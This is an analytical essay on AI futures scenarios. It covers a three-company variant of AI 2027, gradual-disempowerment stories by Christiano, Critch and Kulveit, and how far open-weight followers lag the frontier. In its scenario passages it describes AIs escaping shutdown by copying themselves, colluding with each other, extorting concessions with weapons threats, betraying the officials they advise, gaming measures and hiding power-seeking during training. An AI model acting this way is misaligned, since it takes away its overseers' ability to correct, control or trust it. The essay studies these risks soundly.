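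Agent-4 and Deep-1 would each do best to cooperate while that benefits it, then betray the other once it could seize power alone. Neither gets strong enough to do so, and the partnership holds. One reader asked why Agent-4, the more capable of the two, wouldn't take over. Veld answered that DeepCent's staff trust their own model more than an American one, so Deep-1 could probably persuade them to switch Agent-4 off. He granted that a slower, more cautious merger would have been more rational, and said he had made it abrupt partly to keep the story short.

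By November the United States is behind China for the first time. The president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government uses the same law to move compute from the trailing companies to OpenBrain, because OpenBrain is the only developer near the front. In this scenario, the government can take compute from the leader because a second company has a model that officials trust more.

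The merged company then puts 20% of its compute into alignment and control according to the full text, or 20% of the nation's according to the summary. In *AI 2027*, the merged American project holds 50% of the world's AI compute and the whole country holds 70%, so with those shares the two versions would come to 10% or 14% of the world total. OpenBrain holds a fifth of the world's compute in that story and puts 3% of it into alignment, which is 0.6% of the world total. Alignment therefore gets at least 16 times as much compute under either version as it did at OpenBrain.

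### Other governments take sides

DeepCent also stops using Agent-4, fearing sabotage, but the model has already smuggled out copies of itself. It offers these copies to governments around the world, arguing that the United States is about to dominate everyone and only Agent-4 can help them keep up.

The United States threatens to expel the diplomats of any country that hosts Agent-4 and to cut trade with it. It also offers to share 15% of its AI compute among countries that let American inspectors into their large data centers, and gives its closest allies limited votes on the committee that oversees Elaris. The allies accept. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse because accepting would leave them dependent on the United States. They start giving Agent-4 small jobs, and within weeks many countries have put it in charge of aiming their drones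 and missiles.

On December 4 an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that they might respond to further American progress with nuclear weapons. The United States has just regained a narrow lead and is tempted to ignore the warnings. Elara-3 advises a deal because Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of the threats and don't fear retaliation as people do.

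One reader thought Veld had neglected the most obvious target, the factories that make the chips. Veld expected hackers to damage chips remotely, since bombing a factory would cause much more outrage. In a longer draft, he had estimated that such sabotage would slow AI progress by only about 10%. The reader thought attacks on power supplies and staff could slow it considerably more.

### Dividing up space

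Agent-4 and Deep-2 then contact Elara-3 directly and threaten to use their weapons. They are willing to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. The three systems agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 the remaining 25%, which it will manage on behalf of the United States and its allies.

These terms are generous to the weaker side. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their own chance of taking over the world at 10%, so if the winner of a war got everything, a war would be worth about 10% of space to them on average. The deal gives them 75%. Veld explains that Agent-4 and Deep-2 care about the expected total and don't mind risking destruction, whereas Elara-3 and the people it represents would accept a smaller share to avoid mass death and the loss of everything. That explains why the American side would give up a lot, but not why the other two would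 start a war they'd probably lose if Elara-3 offered them 20%, twice what a war is worth to them. Their bargaining position is also getting weaker, since American compute will soon make Elara-3 far stronger than they are.

Another reader asked how the two systems could prove they had the weapons without giving Elara-3 the chance to destroy them. Veld replied that the systems would attack at once if the talks failed, so they would lose little by revealing the weapons.

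To enforce promises about the distant future, Veld borrowed Consensus-1, the jointly designed AI from *AI 2027*. According to *AI 2027*, anyone who can reliably align a superintelligence with a set of rules can also align one with a treaty, and both sides then replace their own AIs with the new one. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that already obey the treaty, as well as all of its opponent's machines.

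Consensus-1 needs special chips, and making enough of them takes most of a year. For the first few months governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI compute and cutting the fast connections between the remaining chips, which severely damages the economy. Tamper-resistant devices then let auditors confirm that servers aren't training AI, so governments can restore the connections, and data centers gradually come back online from the spring. By the end of 2028 Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development has replaced the ban.

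Only the highest levels of the American government know that the treaty also divides up space. Chinese leaders and the governments hosting Agent-4 do not, and their AI advisers have betrayed them. In the following decades, Elara-3 helps overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, and countries join a world government led by the United States. People survive and settle other planets, but they have permanently lost three quarters of space.

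The final balance of power depends on Consensus-1, which no government controls. In a LessWrong discussion of the scenario, a reader asked how AIs would go from using companies' resources to owning resources themselves. Someone replied that this happens once an AI controls enough military force to keep others away. By that test, Agent-4 owns its quarter of space only as long as Consensus-1 would defend it.

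Kokotajlo found the sequence of upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he often sees such things in his team's war games. He could also imagine the United States racing on and winning, or a third world war. Veld thought the deal could plausibly collapse into war, but wrote the version in which it holds, largely because that was easier to work out.

### What the extra companies change

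The table follows the two stories step by step, using the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* because it is the closer match.

| Step | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Three leaders | Where the difference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful agents go on sale | July 2027 | May or June | More companies |
| First public alarm | Leaked memo in October | Hospital deaths, then the memo | Early release, plus bad luck |
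| A company tries readable reasoning | After it catches Agent-4 | In the spring | More companies |
| Who tests Agent-4 | An older OpenBrain model | A rival's model, on the president's orders | More companies and a more competent government |
| How Agent-4 reacts to shutdown | It does nothing | It escapes and finds allies | Veld's second change |
| Who gets the compute | OpenBrain | Elaris | More companies |
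| A trusted, aligned model exists | January 2028 | About November 2027 | More companies and easier alignment |
| Who holds power at the end | A committee of executives and officials | A US-led world government, with two misaligned AIs owning most of space | Mostly the escape |

Two other stories, neither among these scenarios, would separate the effect of the extra companies from the effect of the escape. In the first, there are three companies and Agent-4 accepts its shutdown. DeepCent gets no help from it and is still working with the stolen Agent-2, so the United States has the lead and a model it trusts, and doesn't need to give away three quarters of space. In the second, OpenBrain is the only leading company and Agent-4 escapes. The government has no Elara-3 to test Agent-4, advise the president or receive the compute, and OpenBrain has to build a safer model from scratch while China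 pulls ahead. On this reasoning, the extra companies improve the ending and the escape makes it worse.

The benefit of having three companies instead of one depends heavily on how hard alignment is. If each company independently has a 20% chance of building an aligned model, going from one company to three raises the chance of at least one aligned model from 20% to 49%. It also raises the chance of at least one misaligned model from 80% to 99%. Real companies use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the gain from having three would be smaller.

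Veld agrees that having more companies makes both an aligned and a misaligned AI more likely, and he is unsure which would win. An aligned AI can usually count on people's help, but a misaligned one can break laws and act without permission, and it does well wherever attacking is easier than defending. He admits that Elaris succeeds in the scenario partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. One reader, who is more pessimistic than most of the team, doubted that Elara-3 would turn out so well.

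The main harm of competition, lower spending on safety, barely appears in the story. Veld expects a close race to cause it, but he gave it little weight because OpenBrain spends only 3% on safety in *AI 2027* anyway. The two followers are under the most pressure, yet they spend two to three times as much as the leader. If Elaris had also spent 3%, Elara-3 might have turned out like Agent-4, and the president would have had no better company to give the compute to.

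It also helps that Elaris, the careful company, has plenty of compute. It can use a slower way of reasoning for a few months and still absorb NeuroMorph afterward. If the smaller NeuroMorph had been the careful one, it might have fallen too far behind to matter by October. A reader suggested naming the real companies in future versions, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have behaved differently and the story might change depending on which led and which came second.

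## Many competing firms and a gradual loss of human control

Extra companies help in Veld's scenario because one of them builds a model that officials come to trust. In another group of scenarios, no company gets far ahead, and competition is harmful because it pushes businesses and governments to hand decisions to AI. Those that refuse fall behind, and eventually people can no longer change course.

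Three texts lay out the idea that humans could gradually lose control in a world of many competing firms: *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). None specifies how many companies there would be, and only Critch gives anything like a timetable.

| Scenario | Companies | Speed |
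|---|---|---|
| Christiano | No number, but AI is in use across the economy | No dates; he worries even if the change takes several years |
| Critch, slow versions | "Various competing tech companies" sell the software, and firms in nearly every industry buy it | Most core companies replace all their workers within a few years |
| Critch, fast version | Five automated organizations on day 30, dozens by day 60 | People have lost control during the second year |
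| Kulveit and colleagues | No number, but both companies and states compete | Gradual, no dates |

The competition in these scenarios is mostly among companies that use AI, in any industry, and a handful of developers could supply all the models. The scenarios are therefore still possible with only three companies at the front, as in late 2026. But having so few suppliers to regulate makes it easier for a government to step in.

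### Getting what you measure

Christiano starts from the premise that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevents, and a company can measure its profit more easily than the good it does its customers. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps whatever scores best, so it will advance the easily measured goals much faster than the others.

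For a while, better scores mean better results. Eventually the easiest way to raise the score is to cheat, so companies manipulate customers and capture regulators, and police forces suppress complaints. Investors still own shares, but their advisers manipulate them into believing their money affects the world. People fix the early problems by improving the measures, until the system becomes too complicated to fix without more AI of the same kind. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Because people do get richer for some time, there may never be a time when most of them agree that things have gone wrong.

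In the second half of the essay, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training can't easily weed them out, because scoring well in training is a good way to get influence. They behave well until society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures. Humans could also lose control more quietly, for example if generals give an order and the automated army ignores it.

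In this story, the trouble starts with AI that pursues the wrong goals, and competition is why nobody can stop. Christiano thought the same basic problems would arise inside a single AI lab in a fast takeoff. In his account, the number of companies affects where the failure happens more than whether it happens.

### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that competition is the main cause of a gradual loss of human control. He focused on processes that tend to reach the same result regardless of which participants carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, where it hardly matters who walks in front. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up.

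His main example is the "production web", a network of automated companies that trade with one another. The first version of the story goes like this:

1. Several technology companies sell software that can run a firm's staff better than its managers can.
2. A construction company, say, that keeps its human managers loses business to rivals that don't, so it buys the software too.
3. Automated builders, suppliers and utilities negotiate faster than firms run by people, so they increasingly deal with one another. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software.
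4. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, with generous payoffs.
5. Banks run by people are too slow for them, so they switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail, and the companies' own boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet.
6. Goods are cheap and plentiful. Antitrust law asks whether consumers are worse off, and they don't seem to be, so nobody can make a case in court.
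7. People finally agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and everyone depends on them.
8. The companies no longer need to please anyone. They use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries either loosen theirs or lose importance. All the versions end the same way, so Critch doubted that fixing or shutting down one company would help.

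The fast version begins with free software that lets anyone set up an automated organization to broker deals. By day 150, these organizations have arrangements with almost every major company. By the end of the first year, one of them is building 100,000 free houses a day, and most people are delighted. In the second year, three of them cover the Earth with factories that build more factories and agree to divide the planet into three sectors. Critch thought a single power could also do this, but that several competing powers were more likely to, because competition favors whoever produces fastest.

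### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues argued that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. A less visible but, in their view, more important reason is that economies, cultures and governments can't function without human work. In the United States, labor earns about 60% of national income, a share that has hardly changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, most of that income stops going to workers, who then have less money to spend and so less influence over what companies make.

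Companies that keep close human oversight become uncompetitive, and investors prefer companies that can grow by adding chips. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes AI even more necessary. A government that taxes AI companies also needs its citizens less, much as some oil states do now, and with automated police and soldiers it has less to fear from protests. Ideas that harm people used to die out along with the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas.

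Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. If the government taxes AI to support everyone, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also use their profits to lobby against rules that would slow them down.

In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues described, people stay comfortable and perhaps get richer, but they control a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. No AI has to seek power for either to happen, and each system may be doing exactly what its user asked.

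### Would aligned AI prevent it?

Critch argues that people can lose control this way even if each AI is aligned with its owner. Christiano disagreed in the discussion under Critch's post. He argued that an aligned company would automate just as fully and produce just as cheaply, but would give the proceeds to its shareholders or spend them as they wished. Its AI chief executive would tell the board where things were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, AIs working for people would try as hard to secure them as other AIs tried to secure electricity. None of this happens in the production web, so Christiano thought its machines must be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

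Critch answered with an example in which an AI chief executive at first checks in regularly with its company's board, which corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will drift away from what the board wants, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch noted that antitrust law makes this harder.

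Christiano called this system misaligned too, because it keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting further from what they really want. The disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and pointed out that small shortfalls compound. A system that preserves 99.99% of what its owners want at each step preserves about 37% after 10,000 steps and practically nothing after a million.

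The remaining question is whether people can stay in charge without slowing a company down. If the AI can work out what its owners want without asking them, the board loses nothing by canceling its meetings. If it can't, a company whose board keeps meeting loses business to one whose board doesn't, and only an agreement among the boards would help.

The researcher Carl Shulman thought governments would bring about such an agreement. By his 2021 figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced about two fifths of the world's output. That makes the main powers few enough to bargain and rich enough to accept some loss of speed, and they already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction. He expected governments to act if their AI advisers were honest about the danger. He also thought that aligning each AI reasonably well with its user would remove most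 of the risk.

Critch replied that the loss of control might be too gradual to alarm anyone. A business culture focused only on efficiency could spread inside one country in steps too small to prompt leaders to negotiate. By the time it threatened a rival country, the first country's leaders would have little power to stop it, and the rival would copy it. He put the chance of human extinction through such a race between cultures at 10% or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3%.

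A week after Critch's story, Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and things still go badly. But he also made alignment harder than he expected, and he later said that every machine in the story is misaligned.

### What human involvement costs

Christiano also considered how much an owner loses by caring about something other than growth. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while another reinvests 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount reinvested, the loss is smaller, about 31%. Either way, the second owner would be thousands of times richer. At 3% growth a year, 10,000-fold growth would take about 310 years.

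By the same arithmetic, an owner's share of the economy shrinks far more if human involvement slows the company down. An owner whose wealth grows k times as fast as the average keeps a fraction G^(k−1) of the original share after the economy grows G-fold. In Christiano's example, k is 95/99, or about 0.96. If waiting for human decisions halved a company's growth, k would be 0.5, and its owner would keep only 1% of the original share.

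Christiano is therefore right if keeping people involved mainly costs money, but Critch has a stronger case if it mainly slows firms down. The calculation also covers only people who own assets, since someone who lives on wages has no share to defend once wages disappear.

### Everyone loses control, or only most people

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AIs can invest on their behalf. If AIs did earn and keep money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. He expected very few people to hold most of the wealth, but thought the people running the leading countries and AI companies would still be in control. With aligned AI, they would also have truthful advisers and few others to bargain with.

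Davidson guessed that humans losing control even with alignment solved was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thought a slow process would leave time to respond.

He then tried to make the strongest case for the other side by imagining a different industry, with about 20 frontier companies, rival AI programs in the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, and hundreds of firms turning models into products. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that tell hard truths. People who object use less AI and end up owning less and less. The AIs don't seek power, but they are misaligned, and they use more than 99% of what they produce for their own purposes.

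Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because he thought power would be more concentrated. He reasoned that an industry with three leading companies is more likely to leave a few people in control than to leave no one in control.

Kulveit replied that formal control often stops being real control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it is used. Another reader objected that British kings didn't lose power gradually, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown.

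Kulveit also asked whom a government's AIs would be aligned with. If they serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the AIs propose. If they serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. A commenter on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* thought corrigible AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down, would solve the problem, but that raises the same question of who would be able to correct it.

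Owning a share of the growth is also hard. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out in 2025 that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic went public only in November 2026, after its revenue had grown sharply.

Honest advisers may not be enough either. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that an AI that follows people's wishes will also follow their wish not to question their beliefs, so it won't make them wiser. One of Kulveit's co-authors thought a leader might even knowingly accept a bargain to stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leave everything to the AI.

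Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objected to the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He expected people to organize, fight over AI and change its course, perhaps well before the most capable systems arrive. Kulveit and colleagues did discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it would fail. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the future is still not safe, since he expected major social conflict.

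*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of control in which people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. The production web meets this definition only when people find that they can't shut the factories down.

### Models and measurements

Few formal models describe this process, and almost no one has measured it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has the closest model. In this model, AI takes over routine work as computing power grows, and people get less of the experience they need to check what it does. Checking becomes more expensive, so more of the AI's work goes unchecked. Unless someone keeps paying for human training and better alignment, the economy spends a growing share of its resources on work that nobody wanted. This supports Critch's view that human oversight is fragile under competition, but the result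 is theoretical and includes no date or probability.

Another model, in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026), covers trade among AI agents and people. In every stable trading pattern in this model, the more powerful agents bring no economic benefit to the weaker agents or to people. That contradicts step 6 of the production web, where people enjoy many cheap goods, though the companies in Critch's scenario later stop sharing the benefits.

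*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the gradual loss of human control in a flowchart, from widespread AI use through lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive, but gives no numbers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that would clearly define gradual disempowerment.

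Kulveit and colleagues suggested metrics such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but they didn't measure these themselves. The stable 60% labor share comes from a period when AI did very little of the work, so it is reassuring only about the past.

*Who's in Charge* (2026) examines real behavior to study how chatbot use can disempower users. Its link to the gradual loss of human control is an argument rather than a measurement. Before people compete with independent AIs, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win while producing work that fits human values less well, the economy drifts toward such work. Testing this would require data on which companies win and how much they let AI decide, rather than data on conversations.

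The published probabilities therefore rest on judgment. Critch's estimate has risen a good deal since 2021. By 2024 he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with the handover most likely in the 2030s. In an August 2025 interview, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, put the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70% to 80%.

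## Open-weight models and fast followers

The automated firms in Critch's production web would need cheap, capable AI, but they might not have to buy it from a frontier developer. A fast follower is a developer that reproduces the leader's results soon afterwards, often at lower cost. Many of the fast followers of 2026 are Chinese, and several publish their models' weights. Forecasters have to make assumptions about how far behind these companies are and whether they could keep up if the leader kept its best work private.

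### Followers in the scenarios

In *AI 2027*, open models play almost no part in the plot after early 2026, when one catches up with OpenBrain's public model. Once OpenBrain stops releasing its best system, followers have little new to copy, except DeepCent, which has a stolen model. One critic used an essay's title to call the omission of open models "untenable."

Some details of the scenario suggest the critic had a point. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, and outside testers find that, with some retraining, it could help amateurs design a biological weapon. The government believes terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilization. They can't do much with the model while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, because it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards. But if an open-weight developer were six months behind OpenBrain's public models,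 anyone could download a comparable model in January 2028.

Open models matter much more in Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026), which condenses a five-year scenario by Daan Juijn, Stan van Baarsen, Judith Dada and colleagues. In 2027 someone releases an open model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos, and a wave of ransomware follows. Organizations that had switched to European AI providers suffer most, because their defenses lag well behind the frontier. The wave eases only when the United States and China both ban open frontier models, which leaves Europe more dependent than ever on closed American ones.

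Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, pointed out that the ban removes a partial alternative Europe would otherwise have. The scenario's conclusion that Europe must bargain for access therefore rests partly on Washington and Beijing agreeing on the ban. There is still reason to worry about access. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch in June 2026. Anthropic said it had to switch the models off for all customers to comply.

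Open models do best in scenarios where the frontier slows down. *AI lights up the port of Rotterdam*, from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, describes a future in which progress is slower than some had hoped, open models become the norm after DeepSeek's success in 2025, and armed groups as well as states get powerful AI. In "The Plateau", one of five scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, American investment stalls and Europe builds on open models that run locally. In reality, American investment has grown enormously.

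Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, expects followers to stay permanently behind the leaders while spending a tiny fraction as much. He projects that training a frontier model will cost about $1.5 billion in 2026 and $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while the cost of reproducing the previous generation's abilities from an open model falls toward $5 million. At that price, almost any company, university or criminal gang with some money could have a model one generation behind the frontier.

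### How followers catch up

Most followers have far fewer chips than the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho. Ho asked whether followers could make up for a tenfold gap by using their chips more efficiently. A new method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader, since one that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the ratio at ten to one.

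Ho doubted that followers could innovate faster than the leaders. A shortage of chips pushes followers to use them more efficiently, and DeepSeek has developed some influential methods that way. But testing ideas also takes chips, and the richer companies pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. So followers mostly have to catch up by copying.

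Fast followers can read what the leader publishes and work out much of the rest. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies had built their own within months. Once rivals know that something works, they know where to spend their effort. But even a follower that understood a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own, and leaders also read what followers publish.

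This kind of copying gets harder when the best model stays inside the company. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead and rivals start catching up after it deploys its new model to users at scale. If the lab doesn't deploy the model, rivals may not know there is an advance to reproduce. Companies would probably also publish less, unless they agreed to share all their research, as the plan *AI 2040* proposes.

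Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, whether or not the model is on sale, though they also move from poorer companies to richer ones. Secrecy can reduce the number who know anything useful. In *AI 2027*, only a small group inside OpenBrain knows what Agent-2 can do, and by September 2027 the company's researchers can barely follow Agent-4's work, so one who left then couldn't explain much of it to a new employer.

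Distillation, as most people now loosely use the term, means training one model on the outputs of another. Ho thought this was the most useful route for followers and guessed that it could shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. It also doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

Distillation works better for some abilities than others. Researchers distilled R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, into several sizes of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, against R1's 97%, and 59% on hard science questions, against R1's 72%. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 84% on the mathematics problems and 34% on the science questions. Distilled models may look better on well-known tests than in ordinary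 use, and learning to reason across many kinds of task still seems to require a lot of trial and error by the model itself.

A leader that keeps its best model internal prevents followers from distilling it or using it as a research assistant. They can still do both with any model the leader sells, so selling a cheaper version, as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini, lets them copy that version's abilities. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) lists using a rival's model as a research assistant among the ways Chinese labs keep up.

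Open releases let followers build on one another's work even when frontier developers are secretive, but this can bring a follower only as far as the best open model. Open releases also depend on companies that often change their minds about openness. Meta championed open models in 2024 and later moved toward closed ones, Baidu went the other way after DeepSeek's success, and Alibaba has been keeping more of its models closed.

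Theft becomes more valuable when the leader keeps its model internal, because rivals then have no other way to get the model itself. A thief still needs chips to run it. In *AI 2027*, Russia's spies steal algorithmic secrets, but Russia has no project that could use them. DeepCent runs the stolen Agent-2 and still moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. A stolen model also goes out of date quickly when the original is improving every day.

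The copying equation from *Agreements Have a Clock* shows the effect of secrecy. With the same invented numbers as before, the gap settles at 9/δ months of progress, where δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month. If δ is a half, the gap settles at 18 months of progress, which the leader covers in 1.8 calendar months. If secrecy cuts δ to a tenth, the gap settles at 90 months of progress, or nine calendar months.

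### How far behind they are

The table collects recent estimates for publicly known models. The general figures and one of the two hacking estimates come from Epoch AI, which keeps a dated list of its findings in *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* compares eight tests with private questions to nine with public ones. The other hacking estimate comes from the British government's AI Security Institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

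| What was compared | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Chinese and American models, general ability (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | | 4 to 6 months |
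| Open and closed models, private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | | 8 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking (Semafor) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The 2026 figure for general ability comes from a day-by-day comparison. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. This standard is generous to open models, because one counted as level if it won in at least 5% of many recalculations from resampled test results. Requiring the open model to score higher outright raises the average lag from four months to six.

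Moonshot, a Chinese company, released its open model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so on scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grew daily until a better open model appeared. The average gap was eight points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year. The same data can therefore yield estimates of the lag from four to seven months.

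Epoch AI thinks its figure probably understates the gap. Developers of open models seem to tune them harder for public tests, which would explain why they do worse on private ones. The figure also covers only released models, so it misses anything better that a leader keeps in-house.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, makes a useful distinction between how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Published lags nearly always give the former, because the latter requires a forecast. For example, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, with a score of 51 on another index. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, had 60. The 3.4 months is no guide to when an open model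 would reach 60.

Percentages are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the gap as 2.7%, from Stanford's AI Index, but converting that to months requires knowing how fast scores are rising.

In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivaled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The release doesn't refute Amodei's estimate, since a company can catch up on general tests and still trail in hacking. October's estimate of six to seven months falls at the short end of Amodei's range.

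By these figures, *AI 2027* was about right for early 2026, though it somewhat overstated the leader's advantage. Europe 2031 may even have open models catching up too slowly. An open model that matched Mythos in 2027 would come at least nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is longer than either estimate of the lag in hacking ability. But followers may need longer than usual to match Mythos because it was an unusually large jump.

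### What people use, and who has the chips

A model several months behind the frontier is good enough for much work. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that using frontier AI for everyday tasks was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods", and that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, while American developers had 33%. Akimitsu warned that this figure covers one platform at one time. OpenRouter's customers want to switch between models, and most people who use Claude probably don't go through it. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest here, says large companies still use Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones. The OpenRouter figure is good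 evidence that developers who switch between models often choose Chinese ones, but poor evidence of who has most of the market.

China's share of computing power is much smaller. *AI 2027* gives it about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. Such estimates can differ because they measure compute differently. Europe 2031's compute forecast puts China's share at about 11% when measured by the electricity its data centers can draw, but about 5% in H100-equivalents, because China's chips do less work per watt. It projects that the share measured by electricity will reach 15% by 2031.

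Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* counts H100-equivalents, and by that measure China had less than half the share that the scenario assumed. Its 5% was roughly one million H100-equivalents. All Chinese companies together owned less computing power than OpenAI was using. In *AI 2027* the Chinese government also pools the chips, and the DeepCent-led group uses almost half of them by mid-2026. China's actual chips are spread over several competing companies.

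Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes an AI data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the 1.1 million at SpaceX's Colossus 2. Huawei, which makes the chips, can't get enough advanced memory. Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

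American export policy could reduce China's shortage of compute faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the sale would add about three times the compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Beijing would also have to allow the imports, which it has been discouraging.

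Chinese companies have therefore stayed as close to the frontier as DeepCent does in mid-2026, with less than half the compute China has in the scenario. Either copying works better than it does in the scenario, or Chinese companies make up much of the difference with chips they rent abroad or smuggle in.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects AI to be capable of transforming the economy. It argued that Chinese labs have excellent researchers but too few chips, and that they keep up by using smuggled chips, using data centers in Southeast Asia, and distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It estimated the American lead at "at least several months".

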